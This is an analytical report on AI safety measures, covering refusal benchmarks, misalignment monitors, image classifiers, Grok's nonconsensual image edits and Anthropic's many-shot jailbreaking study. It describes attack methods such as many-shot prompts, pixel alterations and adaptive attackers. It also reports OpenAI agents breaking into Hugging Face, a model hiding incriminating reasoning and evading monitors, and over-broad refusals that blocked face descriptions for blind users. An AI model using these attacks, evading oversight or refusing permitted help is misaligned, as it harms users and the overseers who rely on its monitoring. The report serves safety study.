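| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Requests for illicit advice | 97.2% refused |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2025 image test | 94.6% to 99.5% safe |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2025 image test | 93.5% to 98.7% safe |
| GPT-5, fast version | August 2025 | 2025 image test | 98.6% to 100% safe |
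| GPT-5, reasoning version | August 2025 | 2025 image test | 96.8% to 100% safe |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2025 image test | Generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The 2023 and 2025 rows are not comparable, so the table does not show a steady rise from 97.2%. The GPT-4V tests counted refusals, while the 2025 test counts safe answers, so a model can pass by giving harmless help or a warning. The later measure is better because a refusal is not always the right answer.

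The 2025 test also left little room for improvement when it was new. GPT-4o scored between 94.6% and 99.5% on it, even though outside researchers had used published image attacks to get harmful answers from that model. The test's requests can't have been very hard. Both versions of GPT-5 scored 100% on attack planning, and after that the test could do little more than show whether a new model had become worse at refusing straightforward requests.

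OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a general improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a fall in the hate category that was not statistically significant. OpenAI says its standard text tests had become relatively saturated and that it had introduced harder ones, built from real conversations its models handled badly, but kept the old test for images.

Its jailbreak tests had changed much more. One set contains prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red, an OpenAI system that had learned to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each area came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which tests whether the training carries over to new attackers. In another test, the attacker reads each answer, changes its approach and tries again, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe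 help in any attempt. This comes much closer to measuring how a defence holds against people who adapt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts can explain part of such a difference, since OpenAI designed its fixed jailbreak set to defeat earlier models. OpenAI gives no separate results for jailbreaks delivered through images or speech, so the better method does not yet replace the saturated image test.

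### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI also changed how it taught models to refuse. In ordinary safety training, a model learns the rule from examples. Reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, which let OpenAI teach them the rule itself. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024).

A reasoning model first answers a set of requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, working through the policy in its chain of thought. A second model, also given the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the reasoning model on the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the policy and apply it. The next stage is reinforcement learning, again using scores from a model that is given the policy. Guan and colleagues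 found that the training carried over to other languages and to encoded text, though the safety examples included neither.

That result is relevant to mismatched generalization, because encoded text was one of the original examples of it. Reasoning will probably also help somewhat with images, because a reasoning model can put what it sees into words before it decides how to respond. For instance, it can note that the photograph shows power lines and that the user wants to fly a kite. This converts the picture into text, as an OCR filter does, but the text can include objects and how they relate to the request. This should strengthen the weak link between recognizing something in a picture and refusing because of it.

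OpenAI's image scores don't show that the safety gains from reasoning on text carried over to images. According to Wizwand, o3 beat GPT-4o on illicit content, attack planning and self-harm but did worse on hate, extremism and erotic content. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored lower than the fast version on hate (96.8% against 98.6%) and extremism, and about the same elsewhere. This is weak evidence against the method, since scores were already near the maximum and the models differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that gains measured on text apply equally to images.

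### Monitors that read whole conversations

Even a model that reasons carefully may lack the context to recognize a harmful plan, because a user can spread a request over several messages or conversations that each seem innocent. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tests it on dialogues about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

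For cybersecurity, OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection and disruption of abuse after the fact. With GPT-5.6 it added probes for cyber abuse and better coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated red teaming had found. With Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals and into using context from multiple conversations. It also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has flagged as higher risk. This is a sensible way to limit false refusals, because most users never meet the stricter boundary, but users whom OpenAI flags by mistake will face more of them.

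For image generation, OpenAI has a separate reasoning model check both the inputs and the finished picture.

OpenAI built its most elaborate monitors for a different problem, misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model failed in ways that existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In the same month, July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company expanded the monitoring.

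The system works in stages, reserving the more resource-intensive checks for suspicious cases. Probes inspect the model's activations at every token, or piece of text, it generates, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. When a probe flags something, automated investigators review the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers (probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and automated investigation), followed by a human response.

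In September OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. This monitoring could in principle help against jailbreaks too. Because the monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions, it should matter less whether the request was typed, spoken or sent as an image. OpenAI has not published a test of this.

The new monitoring uses much more computing than an OCR filter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts its overhead at about 20% of computing. Monitors that read the chain of thought also depend on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and in some tests Astra evaded the monitors when instructed to.

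### OpenAI's layers in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company combines alignment training, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block harmful output, and monitoring across research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, and outside parties test the strongest models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

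When someone tries a jailbreak on OpenAI's public product, the model may refuse, a classifier may block the exchange, and a monitor may detect a pattern that leads OpenAI to act against the account. Most published tests measure either the model's refusals alone or all three safeguards together, so it is hard to know how much each one contributes.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, is an exception. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening for dangerous biological material. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests with the classifiers off. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the outer layers made up for the model's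 own failure to refuse.

SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The exchange took less than three weeks. The earlier version had rarely refused, but the improvement was measured on the same test that exposed the weakness, so only a different test would show whether the repair was general or narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes that OpenAI itself reported a decline in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models for high-risk requests. Trained refusals evidently do not carry over from one model to the next unless the developer checks for them again.

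### Google's relative scores

Google's model cards are shorter. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) describes such cards as providing essential information on a model's limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The Gemini models take text, audio, images and video. One line in the safety results covers image-to-text safety, an automated test of whether the model's written answers to prompts with images follow Google's content policies. Google reports the result as a change from an earlier Gemini model, with no absolute score.

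In April 2025, the model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that text-to-text safety had fallen by 4.1% and image-to-text safety by 9.6% compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google attributed part of the decline to answers that its automated test had wrongly marked as violations. In November 2025, the card for Gemini 3 Pro reported that text violations were 10.4% lower and image violations 3.1% higher than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and described the additional image violations as not egregious.

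Relative scores like these can show the direction of change, and in both cards the image results moved in a worse direction than the text results. That fits the pattern seen with GPT-4V, in which safety training works better on text than on images, though two cards are limited evidence.

Google's figures give the change in violations from the previous model, so they cannot show how safe a model is. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 40% to 43% would both be published as three percentage points, although failures quadrupled in the first case and hardly changed in the second. Readers also can't compare these figures with OpenAI's percentages, and they can add up the changes over several generations only if Google kept the same test and automated grader. Because the test is automated and uses a set of ordinary policy prompts, it provides little evidence about how a model responds to users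 who are trying to break it.

### Classifiers that judge images directly

A classifier that takes the image itself as input is the obvious way to screen photographs that contain no words, and several companies have released such classifiers for other developers to use.

The simplest image safeguards judge a picture on its own. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents a Google classifier of the same name, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and checks for sexual content, dangerous content and violence. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists F1 scores of 88.6, 93.7 and 85.0 out of 100 on these categories, each tested on about 500 synthetic examples. The violence score is more impressive than the higher dangerous-content score because the test sets contain very different shares of harmful pictures. In the dangerous-content set, 67% are harmful, so a classifier that flagged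 everything would score 80. In the violence set, 32% are harmful, and the same classifier would score only 48.

A classifier that checks only pictures can block a violent one, but it can't detect when a harmless picture and a question together make a harmful request. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision, released in September 2024, to check pictures and text together. Meta built the 11-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning its Llama 3.2 vision model on human-written and synthetic examples of conversations about images. It takes one picture, the user's text and, if available, the chat model's answer. Meta advises against using it to classify pictures alone.

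In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 62% of harmful requests when it checked only the user's message, and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. When it also checked the chat model's answer, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged under 2%. The difference makes sense because an answer that explains how to use a weapon is much less ambiguous than the question that led to it. But the chat model has to write the answer first, which takes computing power and complicates products that show text as the model produces it.

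Meta also attacked the classifier by altering pixels in the pictures. These changes fooled it far more easily when it checked only the user's message than when it also checked the chat model's answer. An attacker who alters a picture does not directly control that answer, so it gives the classifier evidence that is harder to tamper with. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts several images at once.

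All these classifiers come with a fixed list of harms, which may not suit the product. Content that is fine in a tool for security researchers may be dangerous on a mental-health service. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, published on August 4, 2026, describes a model that takes the policy as part of its input. The operator writes some context and a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor, and supplies the content to judge. The content can be a request, an answer, both, or an image with or without text.

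Shieldstral does not write an explanation. It computes one raw score for "yes" and one for "no", and the software turns them into a probability:

P(yes) = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

If the raw scores are 2 and 0, the probability is about 88%. An operator who asked whether an image promotes violence could block it at that level, or block only at 95% or higher and accept more misses for fewer false alarms. The operator can adjust this trade-off without retraining, provided the probabilities are accurate for the operator's own question.

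Shieldstral is the smallest of these models, with 3 billion parameters, and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral AI trained it on real and synthetic data from many sources, after converting their conflicting labels into the same question format. The company set a strict standard for data about jailbreaks and a more lenient one for data about the quality of answers. It also created sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe text so that it broke one policy but not a similar one. This should train the classifier to judge text by the exact question instead of flagging anything that looks unpleasant, which is a common cause of false refusals.

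Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches open guard models up to seven times its size on text and beats the previous best on combined text and images. Mistral kept the test examples out of the training data, so the results give some evidence of how the model handles variants and new policies, but not attackers who adapt. Anyone can download the model, as with Llama Guard, and an attacker who knows that a service relies on it can test altered pictures in private until one passes. The service's operator would see only the final attempt, not the failures before it.

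## Restrictions on images of people and on generated images

Developers also forbid some kinds of content, whatever the user's reasons. In 2023, OpenAI applied such rules to questions about people in photographs, and companies now rely heavily on them for models that generate images.

### Questions about people in photographs

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name a person in a picture or judge whether two pictures showed the same person. The model also refused to state sensitive traits such as race and age. It refused to draw ungrounded inferences as well, which are conclusions that neither the picture nor the user's text supports, such as a guess at someone's personality type from a portrait.

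In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. The identification tests used photographs of celebrities, politicians and OpenAI employees, who stood in for private individuals. OpenAI also reports that it reduced the model's accuracy at identifying people to 0%. This adds little to the refusal rate, because a model that refuses nearly every question can't answer many correctly. OpenAI reports no test in which people tried to disguise a request for a name, and it called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

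According to Biometric Update, OpenAI was concerned about places where laws require consent for the use of biometric data. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that the model could still name public figures in mid-2023. By the September launch, OpenAI was training it to refuse those requests as well.

Much of the burden of these restrictions fell on blind people who used the model through Be My Eyes. A week before the launch, Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them. This made it hard for users to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs and social media. Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking for the basic descriptions a sighted person gets by looking around, not names.

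David Redmond, who used the app, recalls that it went from blurring faces to rejecting every image with a face in it. Users were furious, and the descriptions came back the day after Be My Eyes published its statement. Redmond also recalls that the app once gave him a person's name when he hadn't asked for it, so the privacy risk was real.

A block on all faces is hard to get around with prompts, but it stops a model from describing a smile as well as from naming a stranger. OpenAI said in the system card that it was designing a narrower rule that would let the Be My Eyes app describe faces without identifying anyone. Blind users have since asked the app how they look. OpenAI has been slower to relax the rule on names. In one later test, ChatGPT would not name Barack Obama in a photograph.

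### The layers around an image generator

OpenAI relaxed its rules on public figures sooner for generated images. Its older DALL·E generators were meant to block all images of public figures. In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into GPT-4o, which could depict adult public figures unless they opted out, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm. At launch, OpenAI still prohibited some uses outright, such as editing realistic photographs of children or requesting pictures in the style of a living artist.

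A request to this generator has to pass several checks. The chat model may refuse to start the generator. If it doesn't refuse, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and can block the request. More classifiers and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" then check the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI trained the monitor, a model that accepts both text and images, to reason about the company's content policies.

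OpenAI tested these layers on thousands of conversations from outside red teamers, who were allowed to use jailbreaks. It also tested them on thousands of conversations it generated automatically and on text prompts meant to resemble real use. It ran each test with the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe images, filters only | Unsafe images, with chat refusals | False refusals, filters only | False refusals, with chat refusals |
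|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe images that got past the filters, but they more than doubled the false refusals. The tradeoff was worst for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where unsafe images fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and false refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. False refusals stayed below 1% on the realistic prompts, so ordinary users would notice far fewer of them. The filters seem to have caused fewer false refusals for each unsafe image they blocked, plausibly because a filter that checks the image itself doesn't rely on predicting it from the prompt.

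The realistic prompts also produced the highest rate of unsafe images, even though nobody wrote them as attacks. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the prompts came from its safety categories, so they may have included many borderline cases.

### Stricter rules for minors

To enforce the ban on editing photographs of children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures into those with a realistic child, those with a realistic adult and those with neither. On a test set of close to 4,000 images, it recognized 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the adults, and only 80% of the pictures it labeled as children showed one. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. That is reasonable for this purpose, although it meant that some young-looking adults could not edit pictures of themselves.

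OpenAI also applies tighter limits to users it believes are under 18, so it has to estimate users' ages. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that after the company introduced age prediction in January 2026, ChatGPT put some adults into the version for teenagers. Those adults had to confirm their age through an outside service that might ask for an official ID or a video selfie.

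### What each layer catches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports what the prompt check and the image check each contributed in the next major version. OpenAI had the model generate images from prompts designed to produce forbidden ones, used an automated grader to judge each image ten times, and then looked at which of the forbidden images each check would have stopped. The model's "thinking" mode reasons and can search the web before it draws.

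| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 images (3.9%) | 58 images (12.5%) |

Both modes ended up with about 99% safe results. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so it made far fewer harmful images than the other mode, but the filters missed a larger share of those it did make. Perhaps the model had already avoided the obvious cases, leaving the filters with the subtle ones.

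The same card reports a less expected risk, that images can contain the kind of instructions a text filter would look for in a written answer. An expert on biological weapons examined infographics the model had made and found that a few were accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI wrote a version of its biology policy for images and had the monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

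OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published on September 8, describes a similar system with some additions, including a check that considers an uploaded picture and the requested edit together, because the two can be harmful in combination even when each is harmless alone. In a new test with hostile prompts, the two 2.5 models showed the user an unsafe image 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test supports a claim that safety held steady while the pictures became more realistic, but not that it improved.

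How much each layer contributed to safety varied by category. With political prompts, about 90% of attempts ended in a safe picture, and the filters blocked most of the rest. With sexual prompts, the larger 2.5 model, Sunburst, produced a safe picture in only 10.4% of attempts, and the filters blocked 89.1%. A filter failure would therefore matter much more for sexual images. The weakest category was wrongdoing, where Sunburst showed an unsafe image in 2.86% of attempts.

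OpenAI published false refusal rates for the whole system in 2025 but not in either of the 2026 cards. Those cards show that the later systems let few bad images through, but not how many harmless requests the systems refused in the process.

### Grok in January 2026

All these tests depend on a company having decided what to forbid and built something to enforce the decision. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what can happen when a company hasn't done both. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to redraw them in bikinis or see-through clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, including some pictures of minors.

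X's first restriction, on January 9, allowed only paying subscribers to generate or edit images through Grok's replies. Fewer people could then make such pictures on X, and those who did were easier to trace, but Grok's separate app and website remained open to non-subscribers. On January 14, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers, and would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

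Regulators began to act before the second step. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26.

Reuters then tested whether the limits worked. Its reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The sample was small, and the reporters tested the chatbot, whereas the announcement had mainly concerned Grok's account on X.

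Few of these users needed a jailbreak, since Grok did what they plainly asked. xAI had evidently not set an enforced limit on editing pictures of adults to show them in swimwear. Its usage policy did ban the sexualization of children, but enforcement failed in those cases. A tester could find either problem by directly asking for such images. A low attack success rate on known jailbreaks would also have offered little reassurance, since it measures how well a safeguard resists those attacks, not whether it covers the harm or every part of the product.

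### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Companies have long detected images of child sexual abuse with hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. Hash matching cannot recognize new images, which image generators can produce in any quantity. OpenAI had been using a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn to find new images.

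On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for child sexual abuse material, free to organizations it approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material in the US, helped train and evaluate it. The classifier gives a separate signal for whether an abusive image may be AI-generated.

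In a live evaluation on pictures that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be correct about twice as often, which OpenAI also reported. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision would be 10%. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, a precision of about 19%. Reducing false alarms matters because a person may have to look at each flagged picture, including private photographs that were flagged by mistake.

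Early partners reported results that are hard to compare because they measured different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the company's own rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualized children, which doesn't show how many of its flags were correct.

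OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier with offline results, live results and a section on known limitations. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise the company for this openness, which is rare in the field. They also point out the card's most troubling result, which is that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

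The racial tags are estimates based on US categories, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that the field lacks common standards and has trouble working with such sensitive data. Even so, a gap of at least 23 percentage points is too large to attribute to imprecise labels without evidence. They want OpenAI to find the cause and show an improvement. Other developers publish no comparable cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are fairer.

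Organizations that want access must be able to review flagged images and report them to the national center, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). This vetting also makes it harder for attackers to test altered images privately, which they can do with downloadable classifiers such as Shieldstral.

On the same day, OpenAI added a response aimed at the user. When someone tries to find abuse material in ChatGPT, it shows a warning, removes the conversation, pauses their access for 24 hours and points them toward specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, loss of the account or a report to the authorities.

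### Why the finished image is a good place to check

A jailbreak of an image generator succeeds only if it produces the forbidden picture. A filter that looks only at the finished image therefore works the same way however the user worded or disguised the request, as does the classifier that checks GPT-4o's voice. This makes the filter a general defence, at least against attacks on the prompt.

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 support the argument. In instant mode, 156 of the 685 bad images came from requests that the prompt check would have let through. The image check caught 129 of those, or 83%, compared with 87% of all bad images. In thinking mode, it caught 76% of the bad images that the prompt check missed, compared with 77% overall. Bad images that got past the prompt check were therefore hardly more likely to get past the image check. The prompts came from a fixed set, though, and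 someone who could study the image check might find pictures that it classifies wrongly. Checking images also takes more computing than refusing at the start, because the model has to generate a picture before the check can block it.

One limit of these restrictions is that classifiers make errors. In the September test, about one hostile attempt in a hundred still got an unsafe image displayed. Because a user can keep trying, OpenAI also looks for patterns of misuse and suspends some accounts. The errors may also affect some groups more than others, as they did with the abuse classifier.

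Even more accurate classifiers would miss some harm because it isn't visible in the picture. A woman may ask for an image of herself in a swimsuit to see how it would look, and a stranger may ask for an identical image to humiliate her. X's announced rule forbids such edits of any real person, so it blocks the woman's request as well as the stranger's.

No such rule is available for most bullying. OpenAI acknowledges that users may harass someone with pictures whose meaning only the recipient would understand, such as a cheerful drawing of the street she has just moved to. It asks people to report such abuse through its help center. Its generators also attach data about a picture's origin and, since 2026, an invisible watermark, which can help show where a picture came from after someone receives it.

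## Anthropic and many-shot jailbreaking in 2024

Anthropic published the many-shot jailbreaking attack in April 2024. The attack works through the text that comes before the harmful question, so the question itself can be worded plainly.

Context windows usually held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and a year later some held a million or more. Anil and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied how attackers could use the extra space. Other researchers had studied the attack with only a few shots, after which a safety-trained model would usually still refuse the real question. Anil and colleagues used up to 256 shots.

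The basic form of the attack required developer-level access, because chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a made-up conversation history.

### Results on Claude 2.0 and other models

The researchers used three kinds of test. The most important was a set of harmful questions in four categories, which they generated with an internal Anthropic model that had not been trained to refuse. The other two were yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and 568 harmless questions used to see whether the model would start insulting the user. Claude 2.0 judged whether answers to the harmful questions were refusals, and it was right on 98% of 2,000 hand-labeled answers.

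The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer in each of the four categories.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack hardly worked with 8 shots, and its success rates there were too low to distinguish from errors by the judge. It had a clear effect by 32 shots, and its success rate was still rising at the longest lengths, where the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

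Anil and colleagues write that the attack on Claude 2.0 fails completely with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. This summary is roughly right, but the results varied a lot by type of request. The attack drew insults more than half the time with about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time with 256. Requests for violent or hateful content still failed about 60% of the time with 205 shots.

The attack also worked on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. On the questions about psychopathy, around 128 shots were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 give the bad answer nearly every time. This test shows that the weakness was common, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous help each model would have given, because agreeing with an unpleasant statement is much less harmful than explaining how to make a weapon. The comparison leaves out Google's models because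 Google did not provide the probabilities the researchers needed.

Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack tried on that model through its public interface had a 2% success rate. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

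An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have correct examples of it to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore asked for deceptive content after showing the model examples from other categories. A mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone did not work. When they used mixed examples to target other categories, the attack was usually somewhat weaker but still improved with more shots. They suggest that a prompt with enough varied examples could become a universal jailbreak, but they do not claim to have built one.

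### The private warning and the publication

At a disclosure meeting before publication, Anthropic told many other language model developers about the attack and the defences it had tried. Its staff also shared the details confidentially with academic researchers. Anthropic released the paper and a blog post on April 2, 2024, and Anil and colleagues later published a longer version of the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

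In the blog post, Anil and colleagues defend the decision to publish. They had found the problem hard to fix and wanted other researchers' help. They also thought others would soon discover the attack, if they had not already, because it was simple and short versions were public. They judged that models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

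The argument about rediscovery seems strong to the extent that the attack required little more than a longer prompt. Secrecy would have protected users only until someone with a large context window tried an old idea at greater length. It is harder to judge what the private warning achieved, because neither the paper nor the post names the companies it reached or describes how they responded.

Developers had not anticipated that a longer context window, a seemingly harmless improvement, would weaken their safety training. Anil and colleagues therefore recommend that one team check the safety of even minor updates while another looks for new ways to exploit them.

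### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide to an attack that is still too short to work. A model that gives no harmful answers at 5 shots and none at 10 may still be getting closer to giving one. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, even when it was far too low for the answer to appear in a test. They found that it followed a simple law as the number of shots grew:

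−E[log P(harmful answer after n shots)] = C × n^(−α) + K

- P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and log is the natural logarithm.
- E is the average over many questions and many selections of examples. The minus sign makes the result positive, so 0 means that the harmful answer is certain, and higher values mean that it is less likely.
- n is the number of shots.
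- C sets the starting level. If K is zero, C is the value after one shot.
- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the value falls as the prompt gets longer.
- K is a floor. The value never drops below it, however many shots the attacker adds.

If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Changing C moves the line up or down, so the researchers call C the intercept, and α determines how steep the line is. Safety training can raise C, reduce α or raise K, and these changes have very different effects on a long prompt.

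Suppose, as an invented example, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The square root of 256 is 16, so after 256 shots the value is 8 / 16 = 0.5. Raising e to the power −0.5 converts this to a probability of about 61%. The table compares this model with one whose developer has doubled C and another whose developer has cut α to 0.1.

| Shots | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
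| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

Doubling C makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely in a one-shot test, but the attacker can get back to a 61% probability by using 1,024 shots instead of 256. Cutting α doesn't change the probability at one shot, but it holds it to about 1% at 256 shots. The attacker would then need about a trillion shots to reach 61%.

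Raising K would also work. With K at 3, the probability could never exceed about 5%, whatever the length of the prompt.

The example is closest to the yes-or-no tests, where the harmful answer is very short. For a long answer, P is the probability of one exact text, which is tiny even when the model is almost certain to write something harmful. In the tests on deceptive requests, measured values were above 500. The law is therefore best for comparing defences and predicting trends. The rates in the earlier table show more directly how often users would have received harmful answers.

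Anil and colleagues fitted the power law to prompts with up to a few hundred shots. Its simple form cannot be exact at zero shots, where it would give an infinite value, and they offer a modified version that behaves better there. Applying either form to many thousands of shots would be an extrapolation.

### Why a clean repair is hard

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any retraining. This is called in-context learning, and it is one of their most useful abilities. For instance, a hospital might paste in 200 old referral letters, each marked with the department that handled it, and ask the model where a new letter should go. In-context learning generally improves with more examples.

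Anil and colleagues tested it on six ordinary question sets, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, using the model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The results followed the same kind of power law as the attack. If the same mechanism in the model produces both, a developer who reduces α for harmful examples may also reduce it for the hospital's referral letters, and 200 letters might then help little more than five would.

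"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also offers a possible explanation for the power law. In its simplified model, one part of the network averages information from all n examples and passes the result to the final question. If the examples are chosen at random, the average settles as n grows, and the expected gap between its effect and the limiting effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The paper leaves open whether real models work this way.

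The matching curves suggest that the two processes share a cause, but two processes can follow curves of the same shape for different reasons. A comparison of differently sized models in the Claude 2.0 family gives some further support for a shared cause. The larger models learned faster from examples and needed fewer shots before the attack worked. If the cause is shared, a more capable model would be more vulnerable unless its developer took steps to protect it.

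Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) complicated this explanation in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length was the main factor in whether an attack succeeded. Even repeated examples or random text could weaken a model's refusals, although random text contains no pattern of compliance for the model to learn. But length alone can't explain the results for Claude 2.0, because many examples of discrimination did not get it to produce deceptive content. The likely explanation is that a long prompt weakens safety training in general and harmful examples also teach the model to comply. If so, a defence that deals only with the examples would solve only part of the problem.

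### Training the model to resist

Shortening the context window was the only complete remedy available. A model that accepts only 4,000 tokens has no room for hundreds of detailed examples. Anthropic rejected this option because it would also prevent people from using the model on a long contract or a large program.

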